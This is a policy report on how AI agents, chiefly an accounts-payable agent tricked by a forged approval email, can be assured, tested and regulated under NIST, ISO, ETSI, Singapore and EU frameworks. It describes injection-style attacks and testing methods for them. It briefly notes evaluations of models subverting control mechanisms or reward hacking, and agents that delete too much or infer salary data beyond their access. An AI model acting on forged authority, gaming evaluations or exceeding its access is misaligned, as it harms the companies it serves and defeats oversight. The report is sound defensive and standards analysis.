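| 1. The agent can pay only listed suppliers, up to $5,000 at a time, as the finance chief has authorized | Written delegation; software settings; 500 refused requests | Someone may change the settings later |
| 2. Only the finance chief can add an approval to the register | Access settings; a log of entries | Someone else may use the finance chief's login |
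| 3. The agent changes bank details only when the register has a matching approval (weakest step) | It accepted none of 300 varied forged requests and 285 of 300 valid ones | A thief may write a request unlike any of the 300 |
| 4. The agent in use is the one that the tester examined | Records of the model version, instructions, tools and permissions | The provider may alter the model without renaming it |

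If all four steps hold and the bank details on file were correct to begin with, every payment goes to an account the finance chief has approved and stays within the finance chief's limits.

Step 3 is the weakest because it depends on a model's behaviour, whereas steps 1 and 2 depend mostly on ordinary software. Even 300 trials without a failure don't rule out that a thief who keeps trying will occasionally succeed. The company would do better to change the design than to collect more evidence. If the payment software refused any change of bank details without a matching approval, step 3 would depend on fixed rules instead, and a deceived agent could no longer make it false.

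Step 2 would then be the weakest. If an assistant, human or AI, handled the finance chief's mail and could write to the register, it might record the message "looks fine, but check the amount" as an unconditional approval. The company would have to make sure the finance chief personally entered each approval.

Even if this case were perfect, it would not show that the company is safe from fraud, because a thief could still deceive the finance chief. A claim about fraud would need a fifth step, the telephone call to the supplier.

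AIUC gives a similar worked example, in which an agent attempts an unauthorized refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The controls are approved tools, transaction limits, records of each call and, optionally, human approval. Independent testers attempt unauthorized actions and decisions outside the agent's scope. All of this would be good evidence for step 1, but it would provide none for step 3 unless the testers also forged an approval for something the agent was allowed to do.

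### How a certificate goes stale

An assessor examines an agent at one point in time, but the agent changes afterward. The most important change is often a new model, which the provider may introduce on its own schedule. Leong found that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor at resisting a false claim. Such an update would leave the company's policies unchanged and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate valid.

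More frequent testing shortens the gap but does not close it. Suppose 10 forged requests a year reach the agent, each for $4,800, and the provider replaces the model the day after a quarterly test. Two or three forged requests would arrive before the next test. If the new model accepted them all, the company would lose $12,000 on average. With yearly testing, it would lose $48,000.

The alternative is to retest whenever something important changes. Under AIUC-1's requirement E004, the organisation defines which changes need formal approval. Examples include a new model, material changes to the system prompt, and changes that shift evaluation performance by 10% in either direction. A 10% threshold could easily miss the problem in case B. If 10 of 1,000 test cases contained forged approvals, an update that made the agent accept all ten would reduce its overall score by only one percentage point.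 The company should therefore set a separate threshold for forged approvals.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC gives a longer list of changes that should prompt a reassessment. The list includes changes to permissions, transaction authority, approval thresholds, memory and delegation, as well as new threats, even when the agent itself has not changed. AIUC prefers to repeat only the affected tests, provided the organisation can show what the change did not affect.

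The assurance case helps with this. A new model undermines steps 3 and 4, so the company should repeat the 600 valid and forged requests. A higher payment ceiling affects step 1, and a new finance chief affects steps 1 and 2. If the payment software checks the register, a new model no longer undermines the claim about authority, but the company would still want to know whether the agent can do its job.

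### Outside assessors at AI developers

The company can retest its agent after an update, but it can't see how the developer trained or checked the new model. Since autumn 2026, some developers have let outside assessors work inside their organisations, partly because of their own pledges and partly because of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.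 It argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two of the assessors have described their work in some detail:

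- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors, during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce will look at how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

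Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge how much its findings cover.

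#### The Accord's deadlines

Six companies signed the Accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

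- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies must therefore choose an assessor a month before their standards must be in place, and each company sets its own standards. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In terms of the six parts of an assurance claim, the Accord sets dates for the assessor and for some possible criteria, but not for an opinion.

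#### Whether the assessments reach customers' agents

The published plans concern the developers' own models, procedures and internal use of AI. None includes an examination of agents that customers have configured. Transluce's review covers manipulation by a model, but in case B the model is the one being manipulated.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model itself, so testing only a finished model is not enough. Apollo Research was writing about AI developers, but the argument applies equally to their customers. The accounts-payable agent's payment ceiling, approvals register and inbox belong to the company using it, and an assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI would never see them.

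These assessments could still help the company indirectly. If METR found that a model often ignored explicit restrictions, every customer would have reason to let that model make fewer decisions. A developer's assessors could also measure how often a new model accepts forged approvals in a standard set of tasks. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important, as well as access. If the forged-approval test were repeatable, the company could run the same tasks on its own agent to see how much its instructions and controls changed the result.

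## How standards bodies and lawmakers are approaching agents

An assessor can check an agent only against written criteria. If the accounts-payable company writes its own, its customers and regulators have no particular reason to accept them. They are more likely to accept criteria from a standards body, and the company must meet any set by law. By December 2026, standards bodies and lawmakers in several places were working on agents. Most of what they had finished covers AI systems in general, and most of what deals specifically with agents is voluntary.

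### Why a standard takes years

ISO and IEC work through national members such as BSI. A new standard usually goes through six stages:

1. A national body or a committee proposes the project, and the committee's members vote on whether to start it.
2. A working group of experts, most of whom have other jobs, writes a draft.
3. The committee comments on the draft, and the experts revise it, sometimes more than once.
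4. National bodies vote on a "draft international standard" for twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the experts then make technical changes, the national bodies vote again on a final draft.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

ISO plans its projects to take 18, 24 or 36 months. A 36-month project that started in February 2026, when NIST launched its initiative on agents, would end in February 2029.

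Committees spend most of this time getting people with different interests to agree. As a result, competitors and governments have already accepted the text by the time it is published, so laws and contracts can refer to it. But the delay is a particular problem for agents, because the committee's description of the technology may be out of date by then.

The IETF has no national members and does not count votes. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless updated. If a working group adopts the draft and reaches "rough consensus", other IETF reviewers examine it before publication. Working without national votes isn't always faster. Token exchange, which lets a token identify both the finance chief and the agent, spent about five years as a working-group draft before the IETF published it in January 2020. OAuth 2.1 became a working-group draft in 2020, and NIST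 still described it as a draft in February 2026, although MCP already relied on it. Developers can build on a draft as long as they all use the same version, but a law or certificate has to refer to a fixed text.

NIST can publish guidelines more quickly because it writes them itself. It invites public comments but has the final say.

### NIST's questions about agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its request for information on agent security on 8 January 2026 and took comments until 9 March. NIST limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside their own systems, which includes the accounts-payable agent but not a chatbot that only answers questions.

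NIST described three sources of risk: attackers manipulating a model through its training data or something it reads, backdoors planted in the model, and harmful behavior by a model that nobody has tampered with. Case B falls under the first, for which NIST gave indirect prompt injection as an example. NIST divided its questions into five groups.

| Group | What NIST wanted to know | Relevance to a false approval |
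|---|---|---|
| Threats | Which threats are unique to agents, and how they are changing | Respondents could raise false approvals, but NIST did not mention them |
| Security practices | Which controls work, and how mature they are | NIST's examples include human approval of consequential actions |
| Assessment | How to assess a particular agent, and what its developer should disclose | A test with forged approvals would be a possible answer |
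| Deployment environment | How to restrict an agent, undo its actions and manage its dealings with others | The "others" include people who do not use the agent directly, such as suppliers |
| Further considerations | Where research and government help are most needed | None directly |

The question about dealings with others comes closest to case B, but it was not among the nine that NIST picked out for respondents with little time. None of NIST's questions covered how an agent, or the software around it, should establish that a person giving an order is entitled to give it.

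NIST's February concept paper on agent identity has the same gap. NIST asked how an agent can "prove its authority to perform a specific action" and how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf. Both questions concern what the agent shows to other systems, so they don't cover case B, which depends on what someone shows it. NIST also suggested tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that decisions about its actions can take the source into account. This could help in case B, because payment software with this information could refuse to treat a supplier's email as the finance chief's approval.

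### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February, while both consultations were open, CAISI launched a broader programme. In NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the stated worry is that people will hold back from using agents if they doubt their reliability, or if agents from different companies cannot work together. The initiative has three strands, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail:

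- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It also works to keep the US in a leading position in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for barriers that stop agents from working together. The National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source software, including agent protocols.
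- **Research.** NIST studies how to authenticate agents and give them identities, and develops security evaluations. It wants the evaluations to inform the design of protocols and to help consumers compare products.

The research strand is the most relevant to false authority. If NIST published comparisons of how often different agents accept a forged approval, buyers could use them without waiting for a standard, but NIST has not said that its evaluations will cover forged approvals.

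NIST promised research, guidelines and other deliverables "in the months ahead" but gave no dates. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what stops particular sectors from adopting AI. The law firm Pillsbury reported that these would cover finance, health care and education. The firm advised clients to take part because NIST's frameworks, though not binding, often influence procurement and what supervisors expect of regulated firms.

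### What the respondents wanted

In May, NIST published AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. AI 800-5 records opinions and sets no requirements.

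The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, summarized more than 80 substantive comments in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. It found that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one for agents. Trade associations wanted the guidance to remain voluntary, and one representing app developers warned that rules written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

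Several respondents, including Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, argued that at least one layer of fixed rules should sit outside the model. Under that design, the accounts-payable company's payment software would itself check the approvals register. The Forum's support is notable because it represents model developers, which would benefit if customers believed that models could resist attacks unaided. Other requests matched what the respondents sell. Okta, which sells identity management, asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities".

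Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm, a problem that applies directly to case B. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, addresses only part of this problem. Its definition of a control incident covers authorized agents that do harm without instruction, but not those that an attacker has directed.

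### New names from September

The executive order of 29 September changed the terms NIST uses while its work was under way. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by 30 September. By mid-October, CAISI was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

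Terrill (2026) reports that some experts consider the new term "super intelligence" (SI) more aspirational than accurate, in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The change makes standards harder to find, because a company that searched only for "AI agents" or only for "SI agents" would miss part of the year's work. It could also cause confusion abroad, since ISO, the EU and Singapore all still write "AI".

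### What NIST has delivered

| Work | Status in early December 2026 | What it contributes on delegated authority |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-5, summary of responses | Published in May | Opinions only |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | Final on 15 September | Protection against stolen tokens, for all kinds of software |
| Key practices on control incidents | Published in October; voluntary | Limits on access and a clear task scope for each agent |
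| IR 8621, workshop report on incidents | Published in November | A list of future work |
| SP 2400-102, taxonomy of attacks | Draft; comments close on 18 December | A new index of attacks on agents |
| Agent identity project | Comment summary and two blog posts published; project description still to come | Delegation is one of its main subjects |
| Control overlays for agents | Announced; no draft yet | Unknown |
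| Guidelines under the standards initiative | Announced without a date | Unknown |

The token guidelines are the only finished technical guidance on identity in the table. NIST (2026) says they should help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, which is not the problem in case B.

The identity project has the most to offer but is at an early stage. Its page at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still had the status "Soliciting Comments" in November. Instead of holding the usual fixed comment period, the center is releasing material and reviewing feedback as it arrives. This gets advice out sooner, and the August and October blog posts are early results, but an auditor cannot hold a company to a blog post. The final product will be a practice guide that shows how to build a working example from commercial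 products.

NIST's progress is slow partly because it asks what the problem is and summarises the answers before it writes a draft, and then asks again. In 2026 it largely completed the first two steps for agents.

### ISO/IEC, the European bodies and the IETF

Other standards bodies were also working on AI security, mostly without separate rules for agents.

| Document | Body | Status and date | Agents or delegation |
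|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI terminology | ISO/IEC AI committee (SC 42) | Published in 2022 | Defines "AI agent", but very broadly |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management of AI | ISO/IEC AI committee (SC 42) | Published in December 2023 | No controls specific to either |
| ISO/IEC 27090, security threats to AI | ISO/IEC security committee (SC 27) | Draft international standard in 2025 | Covers AI systems in general |
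| prEN 18282, cybersecurity for the AI Act | CEN-CENELEC | In development; the bodies aimed to finish the main AI Act standards by late 2026 | Supports an article of the Act with no separate rule for agents |
| EN 304 223, baseline security for AI | ETSI | Published in December 2025 | Limits the permissions of AI systems |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | IETF | Published in January 2020 | Covers delegation between programs, but predates today's agents |
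| AIMS, an architecture for agent identity | IETF, individual submission | Draft with no formal standing | Covers both |

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition comes from older AI textbooks and would include a robot vacuum cleaner. It doesn't mention a principal or any permission that the agent holds on someone's behalf, so a committee writing a rule about delegated authority would first have to define it.

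#### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, a European standards body, has come closest to finishing a security standard for AI. Its standard, EN 304 223, is based on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. The standard's 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal and assign duties to developers, operators and those who look after the data.

One provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems and data sources to those it needs to function, and requires an assessment of the risk those permissions pose. The accounts-payable company would meet this by setting the agent's payment ceiling and supplier list and by considering what could go wrong when the agent edits bank details. A careful assessment would identify case B. But the company could still decide that the agent needs permission to edit bank details, record the risk, and leave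 the agent unable to tell a real approval from a false one.

Another principle calls for testing and evaluation, and the standard describes indirect prompt injection as a threat to AI systems. An assessor could therefore reasonably ask whether the company had tested its agent with a forged approval, although the standard does not specifically require this.

#### CEN-CENELEC and the AI Act

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write the standards that companies would use to comply with the AI Act. They missed the April 2025 deadline because the work was new and the standards have to match the wording of a law, so a committee cannot simply adopt an international standard written for another purpose. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers risks to an organisation and its objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety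 and fundamental rights.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on the AI Act standards. The measures allow them to publish a standard straight after a successful public enquiry, without a second formal vote. The first of the AI Act standards to reach an enquiry, on quality management, did so that month. Skipping the second vote saves months but removes a chance to correct mistakes, such as a missing category of attack.

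#### The IETF's drafts

The IETF's work is the closest to delegation because its protocols carry the permissions. In an August blog post, NIST listed emerging standards that could help with agents, including several drafts that extend OAuth and workload identity. These drafts cover how one program proves its identity and permissions to another. An IETF working group could define a standard format for approving one exact transaction, but the company or a regulator would still decide which transactions need approval.

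### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore chose to write guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026, two weeks after NIST issued its request for information. The framework is voluntary and has four parts:

- Organisations should assess the risks before deployment, choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's tools, access and autonomy.
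- People should remain meaningfully accountable, which includes deciding at which points an agent needs human approval.
- Developers and operators should use technical controls, test agents before deployment and monitor them afterwards.
- Users should know what the agent can do and have enough training to use it responsibly.

As part of its first step, the framework says an agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department that answers for it. The agent should also have only the permissions its task requires. The framework recommends requiring a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system that has worked well before, which could lead a clerk to approve the thief's request without reading it.

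If the accounts-payable company treated each change of bank details as a high-stakes action, the checkpoint would probably stop case B. But if the company treated such changes as routine, it could follow the framework and still pay the thief. The framework has no test for whether an approval is genuine. That is reasonable for general guidance, but an audit would need something more exact.

Singapore could act quickly because one agency wrote its framework, which is voluntary and did not need other countries' agreement. Organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, so the framework helps them manage an existing liability.

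### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. A provider's duties depend mainly on how the agent is used. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would not normally count as high-risk, however much money it handles.

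David C's recruiter example fits better, because a system that scores CVs is high-risk. Under Article 15, it must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists several kinds of attack that providers must address where appropriate, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The hidden text in the candidate's CV would probably count as such an input, although the article does not name prompt injection.

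A false claim of approval is harder to classify. Suppose a candidate's email says that the head of human resources has already approved an interview, and the agent books it. A broad reading of Article 15 covers the email because it is an input designed to make the model err. On a narrower reading, the candidate has lied to the company without exploiting a technical vulnerability. A technical standard could settle this by listing false claims of authority among the attacks that a provider must consider.

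Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, override its output and stop it. This would let a recruiter cancel the interview, but it would not make the agent check the approval.

#### The timetable and harmonised standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to delay the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

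Standards matter here because Article 15 sets a goal without specifying how to measure it. A provider can follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume the system complies with the parts of the law the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may use other methods but must justify them.

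If the cybersecurity standard left out false approvals, a provider could claim the presumption only for the attacks the standard lists. But few providers would look for duties beyond the standard, so the omission could shape practice for years.

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European standard on the same subject, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ETSI did not write it for the Act at the Commission's request. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the Act also lets providers do the conformity assessment themselves, so no outsider has to test whether the recruiter's agent accepts a forged approval.

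#### The Commission's powers over models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have separate duties. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any "systemic" risks. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

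These powers could affect the accounts-payable agent only through its model. If the Commission found that a model followed false claims of authority so readily that it posed a systemic risk, it could require the provider to act. One supplier's missing $4,800 is far below that level. The same weakness in a model that thousands of companies use might reach it, but the Commission would need evidence of how widespread the weakness was.

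#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software, that companies sell in the EU. It would apply to a vendor that sold the accounts-payable agent as installable software, whether or not the agent's use was high-risk. The act would not cover an agent the company built for its own use, and it generally excludes services that run entirely online.

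The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must design products securely, protect them against unauthorised access and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. If a high-risk AI system meets the Act's essential requirements, it can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Providers can therefore avoid some duplicate work, but a gap in how they apply one law could carry over to the other.

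Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which could include an agent's tendency to accept false approvals. But the reporting system suits flaws that a manufacturer can patch. If every agent built on a language model has this weakness to some degree, a vendor might see no specific vulnerability to report, and regulators would have to decide whether the vendor should report it anyway.

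### The US bills

The US has no comparable federal law. NIST's catalogue binds federal agencies, and the White House Accord is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
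| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals also provide for evaluations, but they focus on frontier AI and would not clearly cover the permissions or approvals register of a company that uses an agent.

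The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act comes closest. But in case B, the company that deployed the agent bears the loss, and it might not count as a third party. The developer could also argue that the agent did what it was built to do and that the thief caused the loss. Even if the draft passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Adapting old standards, writing new ones or leaving it to industry

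These institutions have taken three approaches, and NIST is pursuing all of them at once.

Adapting existing security standards has the most support among the companies that wrote to NIST. Organisations already know the controls and auditors check them, so a new requirement could come into use soon after NIST published it. The approach works well for case A. Its weakness is that it keeps the old categories. For example, SP 800-53 treats deception as a matter for staff training. Anthropic and Microsoft found the same problem in the definitions of incidents.

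A framework written for agents can start from delegation, as Singapore's does, and cover agents' identities, permissions and human approvals together. A single government can also issue one quickly as voluntary advice. But each new framework gives companies another one to compare, and rules tied to today's agents may become outdated. Singapore's framework avoids some of these problems by staying general, so companies must decide for themselves which actions need approval.

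Leaving protocols to industry produces working software soonest. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024, and developers adopted it widely before any formal standards body had an equivalent. The risk is that security comes later, as authentication did in MCP. Companies that had connected their agents before MCP adopted OAuth had to update those connections afterward. Developers gain users by making connections easy, while weak security mostly harms the companies that deploy the agents.

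Adapting the existing standards looks like the best way to start addressing false approvals. They lack a requirement that software outside the model must confirm an approval with the person entitled to give it, or with a record that only this person can change. This requirement doesn't depend on how the model works, so it is unlikely to go out of date when models change, and it would fit into a control catalogue or a European standard without a new framework. Industry would still have to agree on a format for approvals, at least where agents from different companies deal with one another. A company that runs its own payment software can already check approvals against its own register without waiting for that agreement.

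## Where delegated-authority testing fits in the existing frameworks

If a standard required software outside the model to confirm approvals, an assessor would have a definite requirement to test. The test would not need a new framework, because several existing documents already have a similar clause. The table below applies one document of each kind to both false emails. Case A, the $48,000 request, is outside the accounts-payable agent's permissions, and case B, the $4,800 request, is within them. An agent fails if it treats the email as true and tries to pay.

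| Document | Nearest clause | Evidence that would satisfy it | Case A | Could an agent that fails case B still pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat list: OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) for A; tool misuse (ASI02) for B | None, because the list has no test | Described as a risk | Yes, because there is nothing to pass |
| Control catalogue: NIST's SP 800-53 | Access enforcement (AC-3) for A; its optional "dual authorization" enhancement for B | Settings, logs and any penetration test | Payment software refuses | Yes, unless the organisation chose dual authorization or its testers forged an approval |
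| Delegation protocol: OAuth token exchange | The fields for the subject, the actor and the permitted scope | A signed, unexpired token that covers the request | Payment service refuses if it enforces the ceiling and payee list | Yes, because the token is valid |
| Certificate: AIUC-1 | Tool calls (D004) for A; adversarial robustness (B001) for B | Outside tests at least every three months | Testers should find it | Yes, if the testers sent no false approvals |
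| Law: the EU's AI Act | Article 15, on the security of high-risk systems | The provider's own assessment, in most cases | No duty applies | Yes, because paying invoices is not normally a high-risk use |

Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates ASI02 with an invoice-processing agent. The example is close to case B, but it could lead testers to look for a different failure, because the attacker tricks the agent into emailing out sensitive documents. The company recommends that organisations validate and authorize every high-impact tool action, which would stop case B only if validating a payment included checking for the finance chief's approval.

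### Missing requirements and missing tests

An agent that fails case B can still pass an assessment under these frameworks for two reasons. One is that no requirement covers the failure. Token exchange has no rule about who wrote the email that prompted a request, and the AI Act places no security duty on an ordinary invoice agent. Better testing would not change either result, because the agent already does everything the document requires.

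In other cases a requirement plausibly covers the failure, but there is no agreed test for it. AIUC-1 calls for adversarial testing but doesn't specify false approvals. SP 800-53 lets an organisation decide what its penetration testers attack. If a recruiter's agent books an interview because of a forged approval, Article 15 may apply, but no harmonised standard yet specifies how the provider should measure resistance to such a message.

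Anthropic (2026) described both problems in its response to NIST's request for information on agent security. It argued that NIST's publications have no category for an uncompromised agent that stays within its permissions and still does harm. In one example, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. In another, an agent that is not allowed to open the HR system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it is allowed to read.

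Anthropic found the omission in several documents. NIST's taxonomy of attacks excludes failures caused by design flaws, and its guidance on misuse excludes accidents. A draft profile for generative AI listed misalignment as a risk, but the final version dropped it. The descriptions of all seven sample incidents in NIST's incident-response guidelines begin with "an attacker".

Case B falls between these categories. It involves an attacker, so NIST's existing publications cover it better than they cover the deleted emails. But the agent is permitted to make the payment, so detection methods that look for stolen credentials or unauthorized access would probably miss it. A new category limited to uncompromised agents would also exclude it.

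Anthropic wrote that agent security is improving but that there is no agreed way to measure by how much. Existing benchmarks tend to test models in isolation. A realistic test of a deployed agent needs custom engineering each time, so few organisations run one and their results are hard to compare.

A standards body or legislature has to write a missing requirement, but evaluators can develop a missing test without waiting for them. A published test is useful even before anything requires it, because buyers can ask for the results. A requirement is weaker without an agreed test, since an assessor may accept a written policy as evidence of compliance.

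### Where a test could attach

#### A penetration-testing control

In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) gave NIST the most specific proposal for this. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They want NIST to update SP 800-53A, the companion document that tells assessors how to check each control in the catalogue. They also want federal penetration tests to cover prompt injection, tool abuse, memory poisoning and attacks that move from one agent to another. Testers would test a system before an agency first authorizes it and again after significant changes to the model or configuration.

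None of those four attacks is specifically a false approval, so NIST would have to add one. A company can act sooner by asking its next penetration testers to try forged approvals. The main weakness of this approach is that penetration testers look for a way in and may stop once they find one. Unless the company also asks them to send valid requests, they could give a good report to an agent that refuses every change of bank details.

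#### The overlay for agents

NIST could write the test into its planned overlay for agents by tailoring the penetration-testing control and selecting dual authorization for changes to payment details. The requirement would then apply to every organisation that uses the overlay. But NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) puts the agent overlay last in the release order. Siskind and colleagues asked NIST to give it priority and to publish interim guidance for agencies already deploying agents.

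If NIST changed only the overlay and not SP 800-53A, it would create another requirement without an agreed test.

#### A conformance suite for delegation protocols

A conformance suite tests whether software follows a protocol correctly. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording certification results in "trust marks". Software could read these marks and confirm that another agent or service had met a recognised security baseline before dealing with it.

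The OpenID Foundation or the IETF would have to write the tests. The tests could check that a service rejects expired tokens, that each delegation narrows the agent's authority, and that the service refuses a request when it cannot complete a check. They would be useful because members of the OpenID group had seen agents use tokens that lasted four months. But an agent that fails case B would pass all of them, because the protocol does not cover the thief's email.

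The suite could come closer by including approvals. An OpenID protocol, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets a service contact a user through a separate channel while a task is under way. A test could change a supplier's account number and check that the payment service waits for the finance chief's answer through that channel. The test still wouldn't detect whether the finance chief approved the request without reading it.

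#### A certification requirement

AIUC could cover false approvals by adding a sentence to either of its two nearest requirements, and its outside testers would then have to test for them. The certificate would cover only the agent system that the testers examined. Mallah (2026) warned in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, that certifying individual agents while ignoring the whole system gives a false sense of security. Suppose one agent reports "looks fine, but check the amount" as an approval, and a second agent pays because the first agent, which it trusts, reported one. Both could pass if testers examined them separately and used only forged emails.

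#### A purchasing condition

Before signing a contract, a buyer can require the vendor to supply the results of a forged-approval test. Only one buyer needs to act, and a bank or government department could influence products that smaller customers also use. Siskind and colleagues want federal contracts to require compliance with updated NIST standards and to limit each agent's autonomy to what its task needs.

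A published standard could spread in the same way. TPI, the think tank that surveyed the responses to NIST, expects courts to treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and insurers to use it when they set their terms, and concludes that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". A purchasing condition would not cover agents that companies build for themselves. It would also not cover mistakes the buyer makes later, such as letting an assistant write to the approvals register, because the vendor can test only its own product and a sample configuration.

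Penetration tests and purchasing conditions could start now, since neither needs a new NIST publication. NIST could also use their results when it drafts the overlay.

### Old principles or new standards

Many respondents told NIST that established security principles only need to be adapted. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of its response, that agents do not need "a new security paradigm". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called agents an evolution of existing AI and asked NIST to build on current work instead of writing entirely new standards. Siskind and colleagues agreed that NIST should update what it has, though they found shortcomings in three major publications.

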